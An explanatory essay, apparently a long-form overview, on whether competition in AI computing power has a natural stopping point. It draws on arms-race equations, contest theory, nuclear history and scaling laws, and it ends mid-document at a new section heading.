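# Winner-take-all dynamics in AI compute races and the absence of a natural ceiling

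## The argument in four premises

An AI compute race is a competition, between companies or between states, to build a larger stock of computing power for artificial intelligence than their rivals. According to one influential argument, such a race cannot stabilize because more computing power keeps adding to a competitor's advantage, a large enough advantage would be decisive, and whoever gained it could make it permanent. Every competitor therefore has reason to keep going. If that is right, a company or government that holds back on its own mainly helps its rivals. Many people who follow the field think the argument is wrong, but they dispute different parts of it.

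### Compute and the competitors

Compute is computing power for AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, or in chips and the electricity they draw. Developers use compute to train models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. They also use it to run finished models for users and to run research experiments, mostly smaller trials that show which ideas are worth trying at full scale. Largely the same chips serve all three purposes, so a company with many customers and too few chips has less left for research. Compute is also these companies' biggest expense. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

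Few organisations develop frontier AI systems, the most capable systems at a given time. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese developers let anyone download their best models for free, which makes the models popular but keeps earnings low. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

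The American and Chinese governments also compete, largely through these companies. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Beijing published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The governments and the companies depend on each other. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is mainly the private laboratories that know what the newest models can do, and that these laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach.

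Companies compete for customers, revenue and perhaps a monopoly, while states compete for security and influence over other states. If a company loses, its investors can put their money elsewhere, but a state has no comparable way out. A premise that holds for one kind of rivalry may therefore fail for the other.

Being ahead can also refer to either a lead in time, measured in weeks or months, or a gap in capability or output, measured as a ratio or a difference in score. 80,000 Hours estimates the American lead at about six and a half months, because China's best models now score about as well as American models did that long ago. It estimates the gap in compute at roughly sixteen to one. IAPS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gave the United States 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. By either estimate, a large gap in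 compute has coincided with a short lead in models.

### What a resting point would be

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. If the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them stand too. Everyone would see just as well, and be more comfortable, if they all sat, but nobody gains by sitting down alone. The escalation ends there because people who are already standing cannot stand any further. According to the argument, the compute race has no such limit, because competitors can keep buying more compute.

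According to the argument, there is no equilibrium at a fixed level of compute, where all competitors would be content with what they have. Such a level would be a natural ceiling on demand. Continued building by everyone can still be an equilibrium, since a competitor that stops alone falls behind. Shortages of chips or electricity limit how much anyone can build, but they don't create a ceiling on demand, because a competitor short of chips still wants them.

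### The premises

The argument then runs as follows.

1. No amount of compute is enough, because more compute keeps yielding advantage.
2. Enough capability gives its owner a decisive advantage over rivals.
3. A lead, once gained, can lock in: the follower can no longer reverse it by anything it does.
4. Competitors who believe premises 1 to 3 escalate. They spend more, take less care, or try to hold their rivals back.

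Conclusion: the race has no natural resting point.

Premise 1 covers two claims that need separate evidence, because the marginal return on compute, meaning what one more unit adds, can be a gain in capability or in strategic advantage. IAPS offers evidence about capability. Benchmark scores have risen with training compute for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude, and no company working towards advanced AI has ever had "enough". More efficient methods have not changed this, because developers have used the compute they saved to train larger models and serve more users. IAPS adds that nobody knows whether the pattern will continue. Even if it does, a higher score on mathematics problems does not by itself give a model's owner power over anyone, so Premise 2 has to connect capability to strategic advantage.

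Premises 2 and 3 also explain the urgency. Premise 1 alone describes many ordinary industries, where firms always want better machines but don't fear for their survival. If a follower can catch up later, it loses some profit for a while, and a cautious competitor can safely wait. Waiting becomes dangerous only if the leader can use its advantage to stop others from catching up.

The claim that a lead can lock in seems to contradict the claim that the race has "no natural resting point", because a locked-in lead would end the race. The second claim has to mean that the race has no resting point short of victory, unless disaster or outside force intervenes first.

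### Where the argument came from

The mechanism behind premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". He said little about rivalry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it central in *Superintelligence* (2014), which asked whether the first project to undergo such an explosion would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026), a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits him with popularising that term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added compute and geopolitics in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated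 the growth of training compute, expected AI systems to take over AI research within years, and treated an American lead over China as a matter of national security. His essays contain all four premises in roughly the form given above.

### Who holds it now

David Tan gives an unusually stark version of the argument in *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), published by the Lowy Institute, which lists him as an associate professor of finance working on game theory and AI governance. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human cognitive labour. He argues that nuclear rivals reached a stalemate, but that the first-mover advantage of AGI turns the equilibrium "from a stalemate into a sprint", in which each side would rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than let the other go first. He calls this zone the "suicide region", a term from his formal model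 of the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025). In that model, rational players deploy a system even when they expect a net loss after counting the risk. Private liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize can close the region, so the sprint depends on a prize that goes to one player. Tan derives premise 4 from premises 2 and 3, so a reader who doubts that one player would take the prize has no reason to accept the sprint.

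Politicians and executives tend to state the conclusion and leave out the steps. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk from AI. Each of these remarks implies something like premise 2, and Sacks's implies that even a short lead matters, but they don't show how a lead of months would turn into dominance. The plainest statement of premise 1 comes from an unnamed researcher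 quoted by IAPS, who said of compute that "owning more will always be good".

### Who rejects it

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, denied both premise 2 and premise 3 in 2026. The contributor argues that AI is a "continuous, evolutionary technology" and that no single threshold separates those who have it from those who do not. Competitors copy one another's advances quickly, and the contributor says America's lead over China has shrunk from over a year to two or three months despite strict export controls. On this view, whoever spreads AI through its industries first will benefit most economically, and China is probably ahead in doing so. Armed forces need models tested and certified for a particular task, and certification can take over a year in the United States, so the side that fields adequate systems fastest may beat the side with the best model.

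The contributor gives no source for the figure of two or three months, which is well below the estimate from 80,000 Hours. Still, both figures are short, and both count against the view that leads are already becoming permanent. A defender of the argument would answer that premise 3 concerns a future point when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and that copying may not be as fast then as it is today.

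Jensen Huang rejects the idea that the AI race will end. He built Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and led it until he resigned in November 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he dismissed "a race with an endpoint", saying that people will use AI forever and that both the United States and China will still be there. An unofficial, undated transcript, *Jensen explaining how to win the AI race*, attributes to him the phrase "infinite game", meaning an endless game that people play in order to stay in it. He also told Axios that there was "zero possibility" of Chinese companies forcing out American ones.

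Huang rejects the winner's prize in premises 2 and 3 but is enthusiastic about premise 1. He says free and efficient models bring AI to more people and so raise demand for chips and data centres. He sold chips, so he had obvious reasons to like this view, but that does not make it false. His infinite game also has no natural stopping point, and differs from the winner-take-all race only in lacking the panic.

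Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises the objection through a series of questions in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. He nonetheless accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Advanced AI might also strengthen many actors at once. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, examines whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities. If it mainly spreads them, premise 2 is much weaker, though the world would hardly be safer.

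### Truth, belief and escalation

People in these disputes often conflate three questions: whether the premises are true, whether competitors believe them, and whether belief alone is enough to make competitors escalate.

Nobody yet has the facts needed to tell whether the premises are true. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more data, size and compute) to keep holding, in which case superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in all fields, could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. For states, much also depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours.

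It is hard to tell what competitors believe from what they say, because talking about a race brings rewards. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, lighter regulation or investment returns. It also reports evidence that the American story misrepresents China's priorities in AI. The Cipher Brief's contributor thinks Chinese developers prefer "good enough" models at low prices. If so, one side may be racing toward a goal the other does not share.

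Belief alone may nevertheless keep a race going. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how the US government, Chinese state media and online publics in both countries discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek after it released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. They describe a loop in which officials and companies invoke a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to design weaker chips for China, DeepSeek did well with those chips, and American officials took its success as grounds for more controls. US officials also concluded that they had to build faster, although an efficient model might have weakened the case for ever more compute. Because the study covers reactions to a single model, it gives stronger evidence of how such a loop can work than of how much of today's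 building depends on it.

Yet some people who share the fears behind premise 2 want to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about AI in the hands of authoritarian powers and wants democracies to keep their lead over China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" and calls for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Both men treat a lead partly as time for its holder to be cautious. Huang, who sees no finish line, told CBS News in September 2026 that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can".

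Premise 4 therefore requires more than belief in the other three. A competitor that accepts all three might still hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same, or if its lead were long enough to pause for a few months. It escalates when it expects rivals to use any pause to overtake it and expects that no agreement would stop them.

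## When an arms race stops by itself

Researchers have studied arms races mathematically since the First World War, and in their models a race can stop even though more weapons would always help. The nuclear arms race continued long after more weapons had stopped helping much. Both points matter for compute because people who call the compute race endless often argue only from the fact that more compute is always useful.

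### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model follows the arms levels of two countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms grow. Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that a country builds faster when its rival has more arms (ky and lx) and more slowly when its own arms have become a burden (ax and by, Richardson's "fatigue"). Long-standing grievances add a constant amount to this rate (g and h).

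The race settles only if ab > kl. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first eventually wants k/a more units, and the second then wants l/b more for each of those, so after a full round one unit has led to kl/ab further units. If kl/ab is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up dies out, but if it is above one, each round is larger.

Suppose fatigue is a = b = 0.2 and grievance is g = h = 10. With mild reactions, k = l = 0.1, a full round of reactions turns one extra unit into a quarter of a unit, and both countries settle at 100. At that level, the rival's arms and grievance each add 10 units per period, and fatigue removes 20. Countries that started at 150 would fall back to 100. With strong reactions, k = l = 0.3, a full round turns one extra unit into 2.25. Starting from nothing, each country has about 170 units after ten periods, 640 after twenty and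 1,900 after thirty. The equations now balance only at minus 100, which is impossible because a country can't have fewer than zero weapons.

In the mild case, the race stops because the burden of more arms outweighs the fear, not because either country decides it has enough arms to ignore its rival. Each would still respond to a new battleship. The race may stop at a very high level. With k = l = 0.19 it is still stable, but each country ends up with 1,000 units instead of 100.

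Additional rivals make stability harder to reach. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when every pair would be stable on its own. In the example above, two countries with reactions of 0.15 settle at 200 each. Adding a third country with the same reactions doubles the pressure on each to 0.3, which exceeds the fatigue of 0.2, so all three countries' arms levels grow without limit. Several companies build frontier AI, so stability between any two of them would not guarantee stability across the industry.

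Slow reactions can also destroy stability. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model each country as responding to earlier arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. If the delay is long enough, the countries overshoot, correct too late and overshoot further, even when ab > kl. By their formula, the stable example above stays stable for delays of up to about 5.2 time units. This instability arises only if countries react late to their own stock as well as to the rival's. If they react late only to the rival's, ab > kl guarantees stability at any delay. Compute races may be closer to the first case, since companies commit to large orders well before they bear the full cost.

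The evidence for Richardson's model is weak. He tested it on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as spending would in an unstable race. But a country's own arms industry could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival. Smith reports that India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are more useful for showing what stability requires than for predicting what any pair of countries will do.

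### Contests for a prize

Richardson wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Economists' contest models instead assume that each competitor weighs its spending against the value of a prize, taking into account what its rival will spend.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known version in 1980, with lobbyists in mind. Two rivals spend x and y on a prize worth V, and neither gets its money back. The first rival wins with probability

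xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r measures how decisive a lead in spending is. A rival that spends twice as much as the other wins two times in three if r = 1 and eight times in nine if r = 3.

The first rival's expected profit is V times this probability, minus x. It should raise its spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

rVxʳ⁻¹yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)² = 1

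Two identical rivals choose the same amount, so x = y, and the equation reduces to x = rV/4. If the prize is worth $100 billion and r = 1, each spends $25 billion, and their total spending is half the prize's value. If r = 2, each spends $50 billion, and their total spending equals the prize's value.

This solution fails above r = 2, where no equal pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. At r = 3 each rival would spend $75 billion for an even chance of winning $100 billion, and expect to lose $25 billion. Either would do better by spending nothing. But if one rival spends nothing, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, and then the first has reason to spend again.

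Baye and his co-authors proved that the rivals' expected total spending never exceeds the prize, V, in equilibrium, although some economists had read the r = 3 result as a sign that contests could consume one and a half times the prize. In equilibrium the rivals randomize their spending. Each can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so neither will accept an expected loss. Their expected profits add up to the prize minus their expected total spending, so that spending cannot be larger than the prize.

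Results from laboratory experiments roughly match the theory. In 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. With r = 1, the theory predicts that each person spends $2, and the average was $2.24. With r = 3, the mistaken formula predicts $6 each and the corrected theory about $3.90, and the average was $3.34. The test was not exact, because participants could keep adding money over a short period, whereas the theory assumes a single simultaneous choice. Even so, average spending per person was well below the value of the prize.

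Total spending rises with the number of rivals but stays within the same limit. With r = 1, two identical rivals together spend half the prize's value, and five spend 80%. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) find in *From Monopoly to Competition* that, for any number of rivals, total spending on average equals the prize's value once r is 2 or more.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies a contest of this form to a cyber attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. More AI always makes the attacker more dangerous, and a defender that invests more also gives the attacker more defences worth undermining. Spending still converges on the same pair of levels from any starting point, provided that the attacker's returns diminish and its AI does not wear down the defences too fast. If the attacker's AI is very good at undermining defences, both sides settle at high levels of spending.

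### When the higher spender takes everything

As r grows without limit, Tullock's contest becomes strictly winner-take-all. The higher spender is certain to win, however narrow its margin, and the loser still pays. Economists call this an all-pay auction and use it to study research races and lobbying.

No fixed level of spending is stable. A company that spends $40 billion on a prize of $100 billion loses to one that spends slightly more. The two can outbid each other up to $100 billion, at which point even the winner makes no profit. One then does better by dropping out, which lets the other cut its spending, and the outbidding starts again.

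*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out the equilibrium. Each of two equal rivals picks an amount at random between zero and the value of the prize, V, with every amount equally likely. A rival that spends x then wins with probability x/V, so its expected profit is V × x/V − x, which is zero for every x, and neither rival can do better by settling on a particular amount. Each spends V/2 on average, so their average total equals the full value of the prize. With three or more equal rivals, the average total is still V. The result needs only that rivals cannot predict one another's spending, so it can hold even when companies do not set their budgets at random.

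Total spending in an individual contest can still exceed the prize. This happens half the time with two rivals and 44% of the time with very many, according to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (1999). An industry that spends more than it can ever earn back is therefore not necessarily irrational.

In this model, rivals spend the most when they are evenly matched and less when one has a clear advantage. Suppose that winning is worth $100 billion to one company and $60 billion to another. The stronger company never needs to spend more than $60 billion, because the weaker one would not. The weaker company stays out 40% of the time. On average, the stronger company spends $30 billion and the weaker one $18 billion, for a total of $48 billion. The same mathematics applies when both companies value the prize equally but the weaker one has to pay more for each unit of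 effort.

### What an endless race would require

Even a pure winner-take-all contest therefore limits expected spending to the value of the prize, however badly competitors want to outspend each other. The strong form of premise 1, that no amount of compute is ever enough, holds only if the prize is unbounded, growing or misjudged.

The stake in these models is the difference between winning and losing. A state, unlike a company, cannot leave the contest, so whatever it would suffer in defeat adds to the stake. If two equal states each value victory at 100 and defeat at −50, the stake is 150, and together they spend 150 on average. Each can then expect to end up as badly off as if it had spent nothing and lost. This alone may make states race much harder than companies.

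In his essay for the Lowy Institute, Tan describes the first mover's advantage as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". If the prize were truly infinite, Tullock's formula would give infinite spending, and there would be no equilibrium. But states have finite budgets and can buy only so many chips. If neither of two equal rivals can spend more than half the value of the prize, the all-pay auction does have an equilibrium in fixed amounts. Both spend everything they can, so a supply limit determines the level of the race.

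If AI takes over more of the economy's work each year, the market becomes more valuable and equilibrium spending rises with it. A steep increase in compute spending is therefore weak evidence that the race has no equilibrium, because the equilibrium may be rising.

Competitors can also be wrong about what the prize is worth. The historian Niall Ferguson checks the companies' bet in Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*|

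A working paper from the Hoover Institution starts from an upper estimate of $9 trillion in capital spending over five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion of profit a year, and the paper puts the revenue needed at $2.7 trillion, which it describes as ambitious. If the revenue does not arrive, the companies will have overbid, and investors will eventually stop paying. Governments face no comparable check, because they cannot measure the value of avoiding defeat in revenue.

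### Three meanings of "no equilibrium"

The claim that the compute race has no natural ceiling, or no equilibrium, can mean three different things:

- There is no saturation point, so more compute always adds some strategic value.
- There is no stable resting level, so a small increase by one competitor sets off ever larger responses.
- There is no equilibrium in fixed amounts, so whatever sums the competitors choose, at least one of them would gain by changing its own.

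Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, spending another dollar always improves a contestant's chance of winning, so there is no saturation point. But each of the two rivals stops at a quarter of the prize, because the next dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. In the all-pay auction, no fixed amounts are stable, but average spending does not exceed the prize. The researcher who told IAPS that owning more compute "will always be good" was claiming only that there is no saturation point.

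Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's model does not cover military technologies with increasing returns, where each unit of investment makes the next one more productive. A race in such technologies may be able to settle at several different levels, and arms control could move the rivals from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns also favour whoever is already ahead, which gives weaker competitors a reason to look for a different kind of weapon. AI that speeds up AI research might have increasing returns.

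### Nuclear weapons had a saturation point

People who think the compute race is unusually dangerous often contrast it with the nuclear arms race. Once both sides have an assured second strike, meaning each can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, neither gains by attacking first, and extra warheads add little to deterrence. Tan argues that AGI offers no such "safety valve", and that building more chips and bigger models only brings the crash closer.

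By the late 1960s, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, considered American nuclear forces sufficient if those surviving a Soviet attack could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling the number to 800 raised those figures only to 39% and 77%. Alain Enthoven, who had run McNamara's systems analysis office, published these estimates with K. Wayne Smith in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

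Both countries built far more. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, while McNamara was still in office, according to figures the US government declassified in 2010. Outside estimates put the Soviet peak at about 40,000 in 1986. These totals exaggerate the excess somewhat, because they include thousands of short-range and defensive weapons and planners had to expect losses in a first strike. But even a planner who expected to lose nine warheads in ten would have needed only 4,000 to deliver 400.

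The overshoot happened partly because deterrence was not the only goal. Military planners also wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles before launch, so each new missile gave them another target. No fixed number of warheads is enough for that goal, because the number needed depends on what the rival builds. Limits on one quantity also pushed the competition into another. McNamara held the Minuteman missile force to 1,000, but the later Minuteman III carried three warheads instead of one.

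Other causes had little to do with the rival. Smith cites the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who thought that internal imperatives drove countries' arms programmes far more than the enemy's moves did. Nils Petter Gleditsch's list of explanations includes interest groups, the demands of leading an alliance, and the momentum of technology. If an air force wants bombers because its own country's navy has submarines, a saturation point does not restrain it.

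Uncertainty is an incomplete explanation. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) modeled a nuclear war with uncertainty about how well weapons would work and delays before they took effect. They still found a stable equilibrium level of arms.

Some nuclear powers did stop much earlier. Britain, France and, for decades, China kept a few hundred warheads each while the superpowers had tens of thousands. Tighter budgets explain part of this, but these governments also had a more limited aim, mainly to be able to retaliate. China has since expanded its arsenal to around 600 warheads, by public estimates, so even a long period of restraint may not last.

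The superpowers needed treaties as well. They agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972 and to make deep cuts in strategic weapons in 1991. Saturation made those agreements easier to accept, because a country with far more warheads than it needed for retaliation could give up thousands without becoming vulnerable. Saturation also allowed both governments to stop building more weapons, but for decades they continued.

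The nuclear contrast is therefore weaker evidence about spending than it first appears. Smith distinguishes the stability of an arms race (whether the build-up settles) from strategic stability (the danger of war). The superpowers kept building for decades and still avoided a nuclear war, partly because neither could disarm the other. A saturation point for compute might also not stop the build-up, and the danger of the race would still depend on premises 2 and 3.

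In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models how building could stop without a fixed ceiling. His model includes the choice to arm, the option to attack, and the accumulation of weapons over time, and he argues that earlier models left out at least one of these. In one outcome, two equal states build up to the first level at which a sudden one-period "break out" by either would no longer give it enough of an advantage. Large stocks can make a race safer by this standard if they make a sudden addition matter less. For compute, whether building stops this way depends on how far a competitor could pull ahead before the others noticed and responded.

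## What each additional unit of compute buys

The technical half of premise 1, that no amount of compute is enough, is about how much a model improves with more compute. Extra compute has kept improving models across many orders of magnitude, but each equal step in performance has required several times as much compute as the one before.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. As training compute C grows, loss falls along a curve:

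loss = E + aC^(−b)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−b), so a larger b means the same increase in compute removes more of it.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported b = 0.050 for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At that rate, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The paper's formula has no floor, so all of the loss counts as reducible, although the paper notes that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

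Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If a developer splits its compute optimally between N and D, the two exponents combine into b = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Ten times as much compute then lowers the reducible loss by about 30%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents imply a reduction of about 34%. These are curves fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as a universal theorem, since different experiments give different slopes.

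A 30% reduction is smaller than it sounds, because most of the loss is already the floor. With E = 1.7, a = 1,070 and b = 0.155, the law gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.29 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 1.80 | 16.5% |

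Unlimited compute would raise the last column only to 18.3%. The step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP reduces the loss by half as much as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ but uses a hundred times as much compute, so each operation reduces the loss by about one two-hundredth as much. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### The argument that capabilities will converge

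*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) concludes from these diminishing returns that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. If this is right, the technical part of premise 1 is false.

The three MIT researchers compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Both start with the same budget. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times more computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Its effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency) therefore grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold. After t years, the gap in loss between them is

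a(3.9^t × C₀)^(−b) − a(14^t × C₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the compute both began with. The gap widens at first because the frontier developer's loss falls faster. But both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap has to close in the end. With the constants from the table, it peaks after a little over three years at 0.20. After fifteen years the frontier developer would be spending nearly $200 billion on a model, and the gap would be only 0.03. With an exponent close to Kaplan's, the peak comes much later, after about ten years.

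Gundlach and his co-authors interpret such a gap in two ways. They first calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 80 after fifteen years. They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores also opens and then closes. It stays open longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. However, no model in their MMLU data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve cannot show what happens as models approach a perfect score.

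They also looked for convergence in real products. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best model at any price. This is good evidence that users with small budgets are catching up, but weaker evidence about developers, because a company may spend heavily on training a model that it then sells cheaply. The researchers had only the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training budgets. On that measure the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

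The argument assumes that both developers train their models on the same task, predicting a fixed body of human text. That text contains a limited amount of useful information, and the larger model runs out of things to learn first. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the result holds when models learn from their own attempts or from data that other models produce.

The meek developer also falls further behind in time, even as its loss converges with the frontier developer's. After fifteen years, it reaches the level that the frontier developer reached in its eighth year, a lag of more than seven years. In an actual race, though, followers raise their spending too. If two rivals both increase their effective compute 14-fold a year, a five-to-one advantage in compute gives a lead of about seven months, and a sixteen-to-one advantage gives a lead of about a year. This helps explain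 how the large American advantage in chips can coincide with a short lead in models.

### Small differences and long tasks

Critics of the convergence argument can reply that a small difference in loss may decide whether a model can do a task at all. For example, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict the tokens that complete a sum. Those tokens are so few that they hardly affect its average loss, but they matter a great deal to someone who uses the model for calculations.

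A year later, several of the same researchers proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the leader's and follower's scores converge on any performance measure with an upper limit, as long as the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a limit, scores usually do not converge. The exceptions are measures that grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Scores can therefore converge on one measure and not on another, even when both seem to measure the same ability.

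Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails at each step with probability ε. If one failure ruins the task, the model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate has an even chance of completing about 138. For someone who hands over whole jobs instead of checking every step, this half-point improvement roughly doubles the length of job the model can complete at the same odds.

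Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. Even so, if error rates fall in proportion to reducible loss, the frontier developer's advantage in the earlier example grows over time. The frontier developer can complete tasks about twice as long as the meek developer's when the gap in loss is widest, and 19 times as long after fifteen years, when that gap has nearly closed.

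Some evidence from real models fits this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and studies cited by Fogelson and her co-authors relate them to training compute by a power law, although some of the underlying values are inferred from benchmark scores. When Fogelson and her co-authors combined METR's trend with the meek-models calculation, the gap in success rates on tasks of up to four hours opened and then closed, while the gap in time horizon kept growing. They describe the result as stylized, not a forecast. It also assumes that any error makes the model fail the task, but a model that corrects its own mistakes could manage long tasks with a higher error rate.

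### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Developers now spend a growing share of compute in ways that the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann do not cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The model is no longer only imitating people, so the limits of human text need not apply. Another is letting a finished model reason longer or try a problem many times at run time.

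The clearest measurements of reinforcement learning come from board games. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, players' Elo ratings (the scale used in chess) rise by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training compute. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a player's underlying strength rises as a power of compute. That strength has no fixed upper limit in principle, though a player near perfect play has little left to gain.

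Language models provide less evidence. IAPS points to OpenAI's reasoning models, whose scores on mathematics competition questions rose consistently with more training compute. But these scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot show whether returns continue beyond that point.

For run-time compute, recent evidence mostly favours diminishing returns. When a model tries a problem repeatedly and a checker picks out any correct answer, its success rate rises over a wide range of attempts and then levels off. In board games, ratings stop rising with more thinking time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found sharply diminishing returns in late 2025 when models spent more run-time compute on METR's tasks. Gundlach and his co-authors had assumed that run-time compute can substitute for training compute, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If so, run-time compute has the same diminishing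 returns as training compute. But nobody has established a joint law for the two, and Fogelson and her co-authors leave it to future work.

### More copies

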